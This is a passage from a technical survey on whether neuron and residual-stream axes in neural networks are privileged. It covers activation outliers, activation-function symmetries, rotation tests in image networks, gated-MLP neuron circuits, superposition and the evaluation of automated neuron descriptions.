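| Muon | Muon | One per coordinate | No | 361 | 41.0 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 | 40.0 |
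| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 67 | 41.8 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 | 41.4 |

Switching most of the weights to Muon made surprisingly little difference. Adam was still training the embeddings, which write directly to the stream in its stored axes. With the extra matrices, the axes in which Adam updates the embeddings are no longer those of the stream, much as with the fixed rotations in Elhage and colleagues' experiments. When Muon trained all the weights, excess kurtosis was still 361. That model had a gain for each coordinate, which is tied to a particular axis whichever optimiser trains it.

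Outliers don't require a separate gain for each coordinate, since Elhage and colleagues found outliers in a model with a single gain per layer. It seems that either Adam or separate gains can single out the axes. The cleanest test would use Muon everywhere, with single gains and no extra matrices, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

Park and colleagues then trained the last version on one trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. Training took about 2% longer than with Adam. So outliers can be avoided at this size without a clear loss of ability, though they didn't test larger models.

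When weights and activations were rounded to four bits, the Adam model had a perplexity of 14,476, compared with 46 for the outlier-free model. Rotating the models first, using the method of Ashkboos and colleagues, reduced these figures to 16.6 and 14.4. Since the rotation left the Adam model's function unchanged, nearly all the damage from its outliers under rounding was due to the choice of axes.

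### What outlier coordinates do

A coordinate whose extreme values come from the optimiser can still do something useful. *S2D* argues that the dominant directions in a model carry meaning but their extreme size is mostly an artefact of training. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that the size itself has a function, because normalisation lets one large coordinate control the scale of all the others.

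Suppose 1,279 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 60. Normalisation divides the whole vector by about 1.95, so the ordinary coordinates shrink to about half their size, and they shrink further if the large coordinate grows. The model can then give the large coordinate a tiny gain, so that the next block receives little of it. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* finds unusually small gains on outlier coordinates, as low as 0.006 in one example. Removing normalisation reduced the outliers but also hurt performance and made training less stable. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because normalisation has other benefits that the models also lost.

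Controlling the scale requires only a large direction, which need not lie along an axis. A model could do this with a direction spread over thousands of coordinates and still have a kurtosis of about 3. This could reconcile the outlier-free model of Park and colleagues with the claim that outliers are essential.

Attention sinks are a similar case. They are tokens, often the first in a text, that attract a large share of a head's attention while contributing little. Earlier work had linked them to extreme activations. Park and colleagues found that attention sinks persist in their outlier-free model, but without the alignment to the axes. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of these heads have a few huge coordinates, while in the outlier-free model their magnitude is spread over many.

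Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what outlier coordinates do, in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical size was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. They then set these coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens it predicted across all the passages.

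| Model | Outliers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Different tokens before | Different tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
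| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, the outliers make the models more likely to predict common words. Without them, the models predict a wider range of tokens and are wrong more often. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outliers, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

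The outliers add a nearly constant amount to the logits of common tokens. Even where Pythia correctly predicts "States", its outliers add about 5 to the logit of "the", and the other 5,084 coordinates must outweigh that amount. This is a sensible default because "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

The other three models don't fit this pattern. Removing the outliers hardly affects OPT and Gemma. Stable LM becomes much less accurate, but it predicts fewer different tokens instead of more.

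Setting the same number of randomly chosen coordinates to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. This shows that the outliers matter, but not whether their alignment with the axes matters, because random coordinates are much smaller and setting them to zero removes far less of the state. A fairer comparison would remove equally large components along directions other than the axes.

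### Whether an outlier coordinate has a meaning

The description "favours common words" passes a causal test in five models, but it fits the outliers as a group better than any one of them. In Pythia, some outliers correlate strongly with word frequency, positively or negatively, while others barely correlate with it.

The description also doesn't depend on the axes, because the boost to "the" is a dot product between the outliers' part of the state and the unembedding, and rotating the stream doesn't change that product. The training history explains why the outliers lie along stored axes, but their meaning comes from how the unembedding maps them to logits.

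Pythia's training supports this separation, because the bias towards common words appeared before most of the coordinates that later carried it. After 500 steps the model already predicted common words too often, but it had only one outlier in the last layer, and setting that outlier to zero did not change accuracy. Most of the outliers appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and removing them made a difference only from then on.

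Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, objects that researchers have described privileged axes only as statistical anomalies, without giving them a function. Macocco and colleagues, however, did give them a function in at least five models. Guda instead proposes using a vector from the vocabulary as the reference, namely the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict.

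In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda measured how states vary around this direction. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the part of the variation most relevant to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, even in streams thousands of coordinates wide. Disturbing the highest-variance directions in this part changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it only several tokens later. But the reference direction changes whenever the predicted token does, so it cannot permanently label coordinate 17.

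The evidence from outliers doesn't support a label for most coordinates either. In Elhage and colleagues' model, more than 1,200 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer were not outliers. Adam could have shaped those axes too, but a high kurtosis caused by a few extreme coordinates is not evidence about whether one of the others responds to French.

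## Units of image networks under rotation

A transformer could compute the same function using different axes for its residual stream, although its optimiser and gains favour the stored axes. Many layers of image networks can't change axes in this way, because they apply a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately.

Most experiments on this subject use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides many small filters, called units, across the image and records how strongly each one matches at every position. At each position, the units' values form a vector with one coordinate per unit, and a ReLU then acts on each coordinate. Units are therefore neurons, like the entries in a transformer's MLP. A rotation mixes the units in the same way at every position.

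### Rotating before a ReLU

Suppose two units have the values (1, −1). A ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees first, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither entry is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). If we swap the two axes instead, the vector becomes (−1, 1), the ReLU turns it into (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0), the same result as applying the ReLU directly.

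Without the ReLU, the next weight matrix could undo the rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single neuron could then represent any feature without affecting the output. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy model a privileged basis in 2022 by adding a ReLU to a hidden layer that could previously be rotated freely.

### Changes that pass through an activation function

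Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which changes of coordinates survive each activation function σ. They look for invertible matrices A that have an invertible partner B with

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x)

for every x. Applying A before the function then has the same effect as applying B after it, so the next weight matrix can cancel the change by including B⁻¹. They call the set of all such A the intertwiner group of σ.

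For example, let A turn (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 2x₁). Doubling a number doesn't change its sign, so doubling before the ReLU gives the same result as doubling after it, and B equals A. Multiplying by −2 would fail because it changes the sign, so the ReLU would keep the values it used to remove.

| Function on each coordinate | Changes A that pass through | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | A |
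| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Reorderings | A |
| ReLU | Reorderings and positive rescalings | A |
| Leaky ReLU | Reorderings and positive rescalings | A |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to e^(−x²/2) | Reorderings and sign flips | A without its minus signs |
| Power, xᵈ with d of 2 or more | Reorderings and non-zero rescalings | A with each entry raised to the power d |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. Its row applies to every slope except 1, which leaves every number unchanged.

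For a ReLU, the group also determines where the axes are. Godfrey and colleagues prove this using rays (half-lines from the origin). The matrices in the ReLU group are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes onto itself. Conversely, any finite set of rays that the whole group preserves contains only rays along the neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction. For example, repeatedly doubling the first coordinate moves the ray through (1, 1) to the rays through (2, 1), (4, 1), (8, 1) and so on. These rays are all different, so no finite set that the group preserves can include the ray through (1, 1).

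The ReLU group alone therefore determines the neuron axes, whereas the symmetry group of quark colour determines no axes. A unit's index and the scale of its values are still arbitrary. The proof also depends on the rescalings. A sigmoid allows only reorderings, which preserve other sets besides the axes, such as the pair of rays through (1, 2) and (2, 1).

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a five-layer network that classified small photographs with about 87% accuracy. They applied a random change of coordinates just before one of its ReLUs, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. As the theory predicts, accuracy fell much less when the change reordered and rescaled the coordinates than when it rotated them.

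### Random directions that look meaningful

The algebra doesn't settle whether recognisable concepts lie along the units' axes, and an influential early result suggested that they don't. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that activate a unit most strongly. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke. The researchers then ranked the images by the dot product of the layer's activations with random directions v. The top images for each direction also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a convolutional network for classifying photographs, gave similar results.

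Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and that the units' axes are no better than random ones. On this view, a label on a unit could be accurate, but a label on almost any mixture of units would be equally good.

### Counting concepts in rotated axes

Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted pixels instead. They assembled a collection of images with labels marking the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activity was in the top 0.5% of its values across the whole collection. They then scored the overlap between these regions and the labelled regions for each concept, dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in either. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is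 above 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognises scenes, human raters judged 71% of the automatic labels on interpretable units to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

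When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of this layer, the rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The number fell steadily as they increased the rotation in the same direction. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects, and the count dropped in both.

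The rotation didn't destroy any information. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower part of an AlexNet and retrained the upper layers, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. This is consistent with the damage Godfrey and colleagues saw, because they rotated before a ReLU, while Zhou and colleagues rotated after the convolutional layers' last ReLU, where the next weight matrix can undo the rotation.

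Szegedy and Bau reached different conclusions largely because they measured different things. Szegedy looked at a handful of top images, which cover only the extreme end of a direction's range, while Bau used Network Dissection, which compares regions across the whole collection. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a rotated direction consistently show heads, but the direction scores lower over all the images than the best single unit does. Images that project strongly onto the same direction probably have similar activations in other respects too, which would explain why they look alike.

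People can also be too confident about what such images have in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed participants the top images for features of six image models and asked them to describe each feature. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their descriptions of those features agreed the least.

Colin and colleagues object that Network Dissection can find only concepts in its fixed vocabulary, and that matching one of those concepts isn't the same as being interpretable to people. These objections matter less when comparing two sets of axes, because there is no obvious reason why the vocabulary would favour the original ones. The 80% figure counts distinct concepts, so several rotated axes that detect the same concept add only one to the total.

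### Removing the ReLU

The rotation test shows that AlexNet's own axes are better than random ones, but not why. Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the ReLU is responsible. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Like a transformer, it adds each block's output to a running vector, but unlike a transformer, it then applies a ReLU to the sum. They trained a version without this ReLU, which still classified 76.1% of photographs correctly. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer network that has no activation function at that point.

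In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of units that matched a concept fell as the axes rotated, as in AlexNet. In the modified version it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose.

This supports the idea that the ReLU gives the original axes their advantage. However, the two networks without it had far fewer interpretable units than an ordinary ResNet-50, whichever axes were used. The measurement may exaggerate this drop because Network Dissection uses only a unit's highest values. It misses any concept that a unit marks with strongly negative values, which are possible only without the ReLU.

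The rise in ConvNeXt doesn't follow from the symmetry argument. If nothing distinguished the original axes, rotating them would make no difference on average. The rise suggests that something other than an activation function makes them worse than random axes. Gains or the optimiser could be the cause, and Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the effects of the training algorithm. They trained the modified ResNet-50 with SGD, which treats all axes alike, so that network's flat result is easier to explain.

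### Moving the axes of the activation function

Taking out a ReLU removes a nonlinear step as well as its axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, kept the nonlinear step and moved the axes instead. The function tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Networks normally apply it to each stored coordinate, but Bird applied it along a rotated set of perpendicular axes b₁, b₂ and so on:

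σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ

The choice of axes changes what the function does. Tanh applied along the stored axes shrinks (2, 0) to about (0.96, 0). Along axes at 45 degrees to the stored ones, the same vector has two coordinates of size √2. Tanh shrinks each to about 0.89, which gives about (1.26, 0) in the stored axes.

Bird used this function in small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it. To find where the compressed vectors lie, Bird swept a cone around the plane through each pair of axes and recorded the share of vectors inside the cone at each angle. In a 24-neuron model, very few vectors fell inside the cone before training. After training, the share peaked whenever the cone pointed along one of the rotated axes. In a 10-neuron model, Bird also swept the cone through planes of the stored axes and of random axes, and found no comparable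 pattern.

No activation function came before the compressed vectors in these models, so tanh could not push them towards its own axes directly. It could affect their positions only by changing what the earlier weights learned. Bird avoided other causes of special axes by using SGD with momentum, Gaussian starting weights and no normalisation. The task was reconstruction because a classifier has one output per class, which could also favour certain axes.

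Bird then removed the special axes altogether. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh with a version that depends only on a vector's length:

σ(x) = tanh(|x|) x/|x|

This version shrinks a vector of length 2 to length 0.96, whatever its direction. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) defines the general class as functions for which rotating the input rotates the output in the same way.

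Bird trained autoencoders on small colour photographs, five with ordinary tanh and five with a rotation-symmetric version, keeping everything else the same. With ordinary tanh, the compressed vectors gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or midway between them. With the rotation-symmetric version, they stayed spread out. Bird also counted the vectors that lay close to a plane through two axes. Early in training, the count was about 2,000 for both kinds of network. It rose to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh but stayed near 2,000 with the rotation-symmetric version. One image can count towards several planes, so these numbers aren't shares of the images.

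A leaky ReLU and its rotation-symmetric counterpart differed in a similar way. In deeper networks, the rotation-symmetric tanh also produced some clusters, but they didn't line up with the axes. The data can therefore cause clustering by itself, while the activation function determines whether the clusters lie along particular axes.

These experiments are stronger evidence about the cause than a rotation test. A rotation test compares the axes of one finished network with random ones. The activation function acts along the original axes, but the optimiser, the normalisation and the starting weights may favour them too. Bird changed only the activation function and trained again, so any consistent difference must come from that change. The prediction is also more specific, because the clusters have to appear along the axes Bird chose rather than the stored ones. However, Bird's main models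 are small, compressing images into 10 to 24 numbers, and Bird judged much of the evidence by eye from plots.

### Special axes without concepts

Bird's clusters show where the vectors lie but don't show what they represent. In some planes of the 24-neuron model, the cone contained about 90% of the test images at its peak. If nearly all the digits lie close to one axis, knowing that an image lies close to it doesn't help much in identifying its digit.

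Bird looked for concepts along the rotated axes. One hand-picked neuron was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as a response to the absence of sky and water. Other neurons showed no such pattern, and Bird calls the evidence preliminary. Vectors can also settle between the special directions instead of along them, as they did in small models when Bird replaced the perpendicular axes with evenly spread directions, numbering one more than the neurons.

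In AlexNet, too, an axis can be special without representing a concept. The ReLU acts in the same way on all 256 units of the last convolutional layer, but Bau and colleagues' raters found only 194 of them interpretable. In the second layer, they found 126 of 256 interpretable.

What a unit detects depends on the training data and the task. Zhou and colleagues examined a network trained to add colour to black-and-white images and found that almost none of its units detected colours. When they retrained an object-recognition AlexNet to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units still detected the same concepts. Unit 15 changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, although its axis was equally special before and after retraining.

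Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values separately. Adding it to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of concept detectors among the units, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation helps a network rotate its axes during training. The calculations by Godfrey and colleagues don't directly support this, because in a ReLU network batch normalisation adds only further rescalings of individual units, not rotations.

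Many units in image networks are also polysemantic, so Colin and colleagues tested directions from sparse autoencoders instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the lack of a privileged basis among the problems with studying neurons, but layers with a ReLU do have a privileged basis, even if every unit is polysemantic.

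Learned directions don't necessarily match human concepts either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that researchers usually want a dictionary to have many more directions than neurons, with the directions nearly perpendicular to one another and only a few active at a time. They argue that a dictionary can have all three properties without matching anything a person would recognise. To test the dictionaries, they had a language model describe a direction and then predict, from that description, where in an image the direction would be active. The accuracy of these predictions didn't correlate with the standard measures of a dictionary's quality, and those measures didn't correlate with one another.

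## MLP neurons and learned features in language models

Mixing two MLP neurons of a language model changes its output, as in the ReLU layers of image networks. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU, so we can only reorder its neurons if we want to keep the output the same. Most recent models use gated MLPs, which allow a little more freedom.

### The free choices in a gated neuron

A gated neuron has three vectors. The gate vector g and the up vector u both read from the normalised stream x, and the down vector d writes to the stream. In the formula that Arora and colleagues give for the Llama 3 design, each neuron adds

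SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) × d

SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The neuron's activation is the number that multiplies d.

Suppose g·x = 2 and u·x = 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 5.28 and the neuron adds 5.28d. Now multiply u by −2 and d by −1/2. The activation becomes −10.57, but the neuron still adds −10.57 × (−d/2) = 5.28d. Any nonzero factor works the same way, provided d is divided by it. The gate vector g allows no such change, because no single factor on d could correct for it on every input. Doubling g gives SiLU(4) ≈ 3.93, more than twice 1.76, and reversing it gives SiLU(−2) ≈ −0.24.

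| Type of MLP | Free choices | Fixed by the function |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Order, scale of the activation | Sign |
| GELU | Order | Scale and sign |
| Gated, with SiLU | Order, scale and sign of the activation | Scale and sign of the gate |

Weight decay partly fixes the scale, because for a given product of the lengths of u and d, the sum of the squared lengths is smallest when the lengths are equal. It doesn't affect the sign, since a vector and its negative have the same length.

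The free sign affects how we read published labels. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and write "L23/N8079−" for the negative side of neuron 8,079 in layer 23. In an equivalent copy of the model, the same behaviour could belong to the positive side. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with this kind of label. When its activation is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its stored down vector, which promotes the word "John". Reversing both u and d would make the activation positive, and the neuron would still promote "John".

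A neuron's index and scale are therefore conventions, as is its sign in gated models. In every equivalent copy of the model, the same inputs open the gate and the neuron then makes the same contribution to the stream. Rotating the stream changes the coordinates of every vector that reads from or writes to it, but each of the neuron's three vectors keeps its direction relative to the others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

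### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

A circuit is a small set of a model's units that accounts for some behaviour. If the neuron axes matter to the computation, circuits made of neurons should be smaller than circuits made of arbitrary coordinates. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence has a partner in which the subject switches between singular and plural. They measured the behaviour as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

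They first gave every unit a score for its influence on this difference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. A neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position. They then kept the highest-scoring units, set all the others to their average values, and measured faithfulness, the share of the logit difference that remained, on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, setting the chosen units to their averages and keeping the rest. If the chosen units form a complete circuit, no difference should remain in this second test.

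Circuits made from the MLP's neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made from the MLP's outputs, which use the residual stream's coordinates. Results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features still did somewhat better than neurons at this stage, but the remaining gap came from how the units were scored. The first method, integrated gradients, moves a unit in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original, and averages the slope of the logit difference along the way. A newer method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This matched SAE features, which need a separately trained dictionary.

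Both methods multiply the change in a unit's value by a slope. If we double a neuron's activation and halve its down vector, the slope halves and the score stays the same, so the ranking of neurons doesn't depend on the free choices of scale and sign. But we could rotate the stream's coordinates so that the average difference between singular and plural in one layer's output lies along a single coordinate. The factor of 100 therefore compares the neurons with the stream's stored axes, not with the best axes we could find.

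Arora and colleagues only hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the factor of 100. An appendix to their paper gives some support for this. Neuron scores vary more than those of other coordinates and include more extreme values, so a few neurons account for a large share of the total effect. We would expect this if the influence lies along the neuron axes, because mixing the axes would average out the scores. The highest-scoring neurons are also spread across the model's layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates are mostly in the last two. A more direct test would rotate the 14,336 neuron activations of each layer and look for circuits in the rotated axes. Unlike the comparison with MLP outputs, this would keep the position in the network and the number of coordinates the same.

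The appendix also examines what the neurons in one circuit respond to. For "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is singular or plural. The important neurons at "cars", just before the verb, are in very late layers and encode whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural. Neuron 4,140 of layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and a plural form of a Russian word for "deep blue".

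In a second task, the chat version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 influential neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name another state's capital. Across 50 such questions, changing only neuron 8,079 of layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state. Picking neurons by their descriptions could have made the groups look tidier than they are, but the changed answers don't depend on the descriptions.

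### Groups of neurons that recur

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. They linked neurons that were influential together more often than expected by chance, and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128. They then tested on new passages whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether keeping the group while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction.

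One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the group's effect with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. On random passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all 86,016 neurons in six of the model's layers, except for these six and four others that are active on almost everything, gave 0.053.

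| Function | Neurons | End of the passage | Usual prediction | Without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | "services play an" | essential | crucial |
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "so that there" | are | is |
| Copying a name used earlier | 7 | "should check the" | Delta | location |
| Addition | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

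At least one group passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The figure fell to 3.3% when one group had to account for at least 12 layers. Most predictions therefore have no explanation of this kind yet. Shilov and colleagues note that their method could miss groups, for example because it uses only the last token of each passage.

The groups also complicate labels on single neurons. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons barely changes the prediction, because the others compensate. Neuron 11,888 of layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the other five are removed, but the group also works without it. The label "promotes words that start with a vowel" therefore fairly describes what this neuron contributes, but doesn't mean the neuron is necessary for predicting words after "an". In the group that copies names, by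 contrast, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022, gives one reason why a neuron with a privileged axis may still have no simple description. A network can represent far more features than it has neurons, each with its own direction, if the directions overlap and few features are active at once.

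*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three ordinary colours and two neurons. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. To detect red, the next layer can take the dot product with the red direction and apply a ReLU. Red gives 1, while green and blue each give −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 0. This works perfectly when only one colour occurs at a time. If red and green occur together, their sum is (1/2, √3/2), and their detectors each give 1/2 instead of 1.

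The second neuron in this example is positive on green and negative on blue, so neither colour alone describes it. Rotating the axes can't fix this, because three directions 120 degrees apart can't all lie along two perpendicular axes. This problem differs from that of quark colour, where nothing singles out the red axis. In superposition, a ReLU may single out the neuron's axis, but "detects green" is still wrong or incomplete because several features have components along that axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this difficulty as a mismatch between the axes supplied by the architecture and the directions learned in training, and gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

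A neuron that responds to more than one feature doesn't prove that the network uses superposition. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. For example, two features could lie along perpendicular directions that fall between the neuron axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A researcher could separate these features by rotating the axes, but no rotation could separate three colours in two dimensions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats superposition in large language models as an unconfirmed hypothesis. It adds that dictionary learning methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

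A small layer of neurons can approximate the outputs of a much larger one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with a layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce that layer's outputs, which it did with a normalised squared error of 0.078. This test is more realistic than earlier toy models because the original features came from training on real text. But the small MLP was trained only to copy another layer, so a language model trained from the start with 1,024 neurons might use them differently.

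In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The main reasons are that overlapping features everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the stream. The sizes of Llama 3.1 8B support the second reason, since all its MLP neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 coordinates, or about 112 neurons per coordinate. If Linsefors is right, a label on an MLP neuron is more likely to be true than a label on a stream coordinate, for a reason unrelated to which rotations are allowed.

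### Other reasons a neuron can look confused

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data but some standard architectural improvements. One famous circuit seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads the combination.

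Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its response to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responds to two unrelated things.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these numbers depend on how weak an activation one counts and how broadly one defines a single job. A neuron can also have a coherent history without having a true one-line description. The label "detects 'iy'" is false of the neuron that also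 responds to "do it yourself", whether the second response came from superposition or from gradual growth. The reply therefore supports using neurons as units of study more than it supports giving them short labels.

Shone and Dunlap suggest in their first piece that confusion also arises because researchers usually describe what activates a neuron and ignore what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron promotes "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common except the next word. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

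This suggests a better label, such as "promotes 'John' when the context calls for it", though it doesn't show that the neuron responds to only one thing. Such a label also fits the symmetries well, because it describes what the neuron adds to the residual stream and not the sign of its activation.

### How well descriptions predict activity

The automatic descriptions that Arora and colleagues used came from an earlier project, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron. Another model then tried to predict the neuron's activity from each candidate, and the project kept the candidate that gave the best predictions. The resulting descriptions still miss the fairly simple roles of two neurons. The description of neuron 4,140 of layer 17 begins "words indicating qualities or categories", but Arora and colleagues concluded from the examples that activate it most strongly that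 it responds to plural nouns. The description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller ones called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways.

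In the detection test, another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy. The description "US states" would pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado, because random passages seldom mention any state. The simulation test is stricter. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back values that another model had predicted for each token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

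The simulation result applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, because neurons have most of their influence when their activity is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A description may therefore be accurate for the activations that affect the output even if it is poor for the rest.

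The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far this sparsity extends. Tigges and colleagues left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. The post also reports how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a full account of one prediction would need about 20 times as many labels in the largest model.

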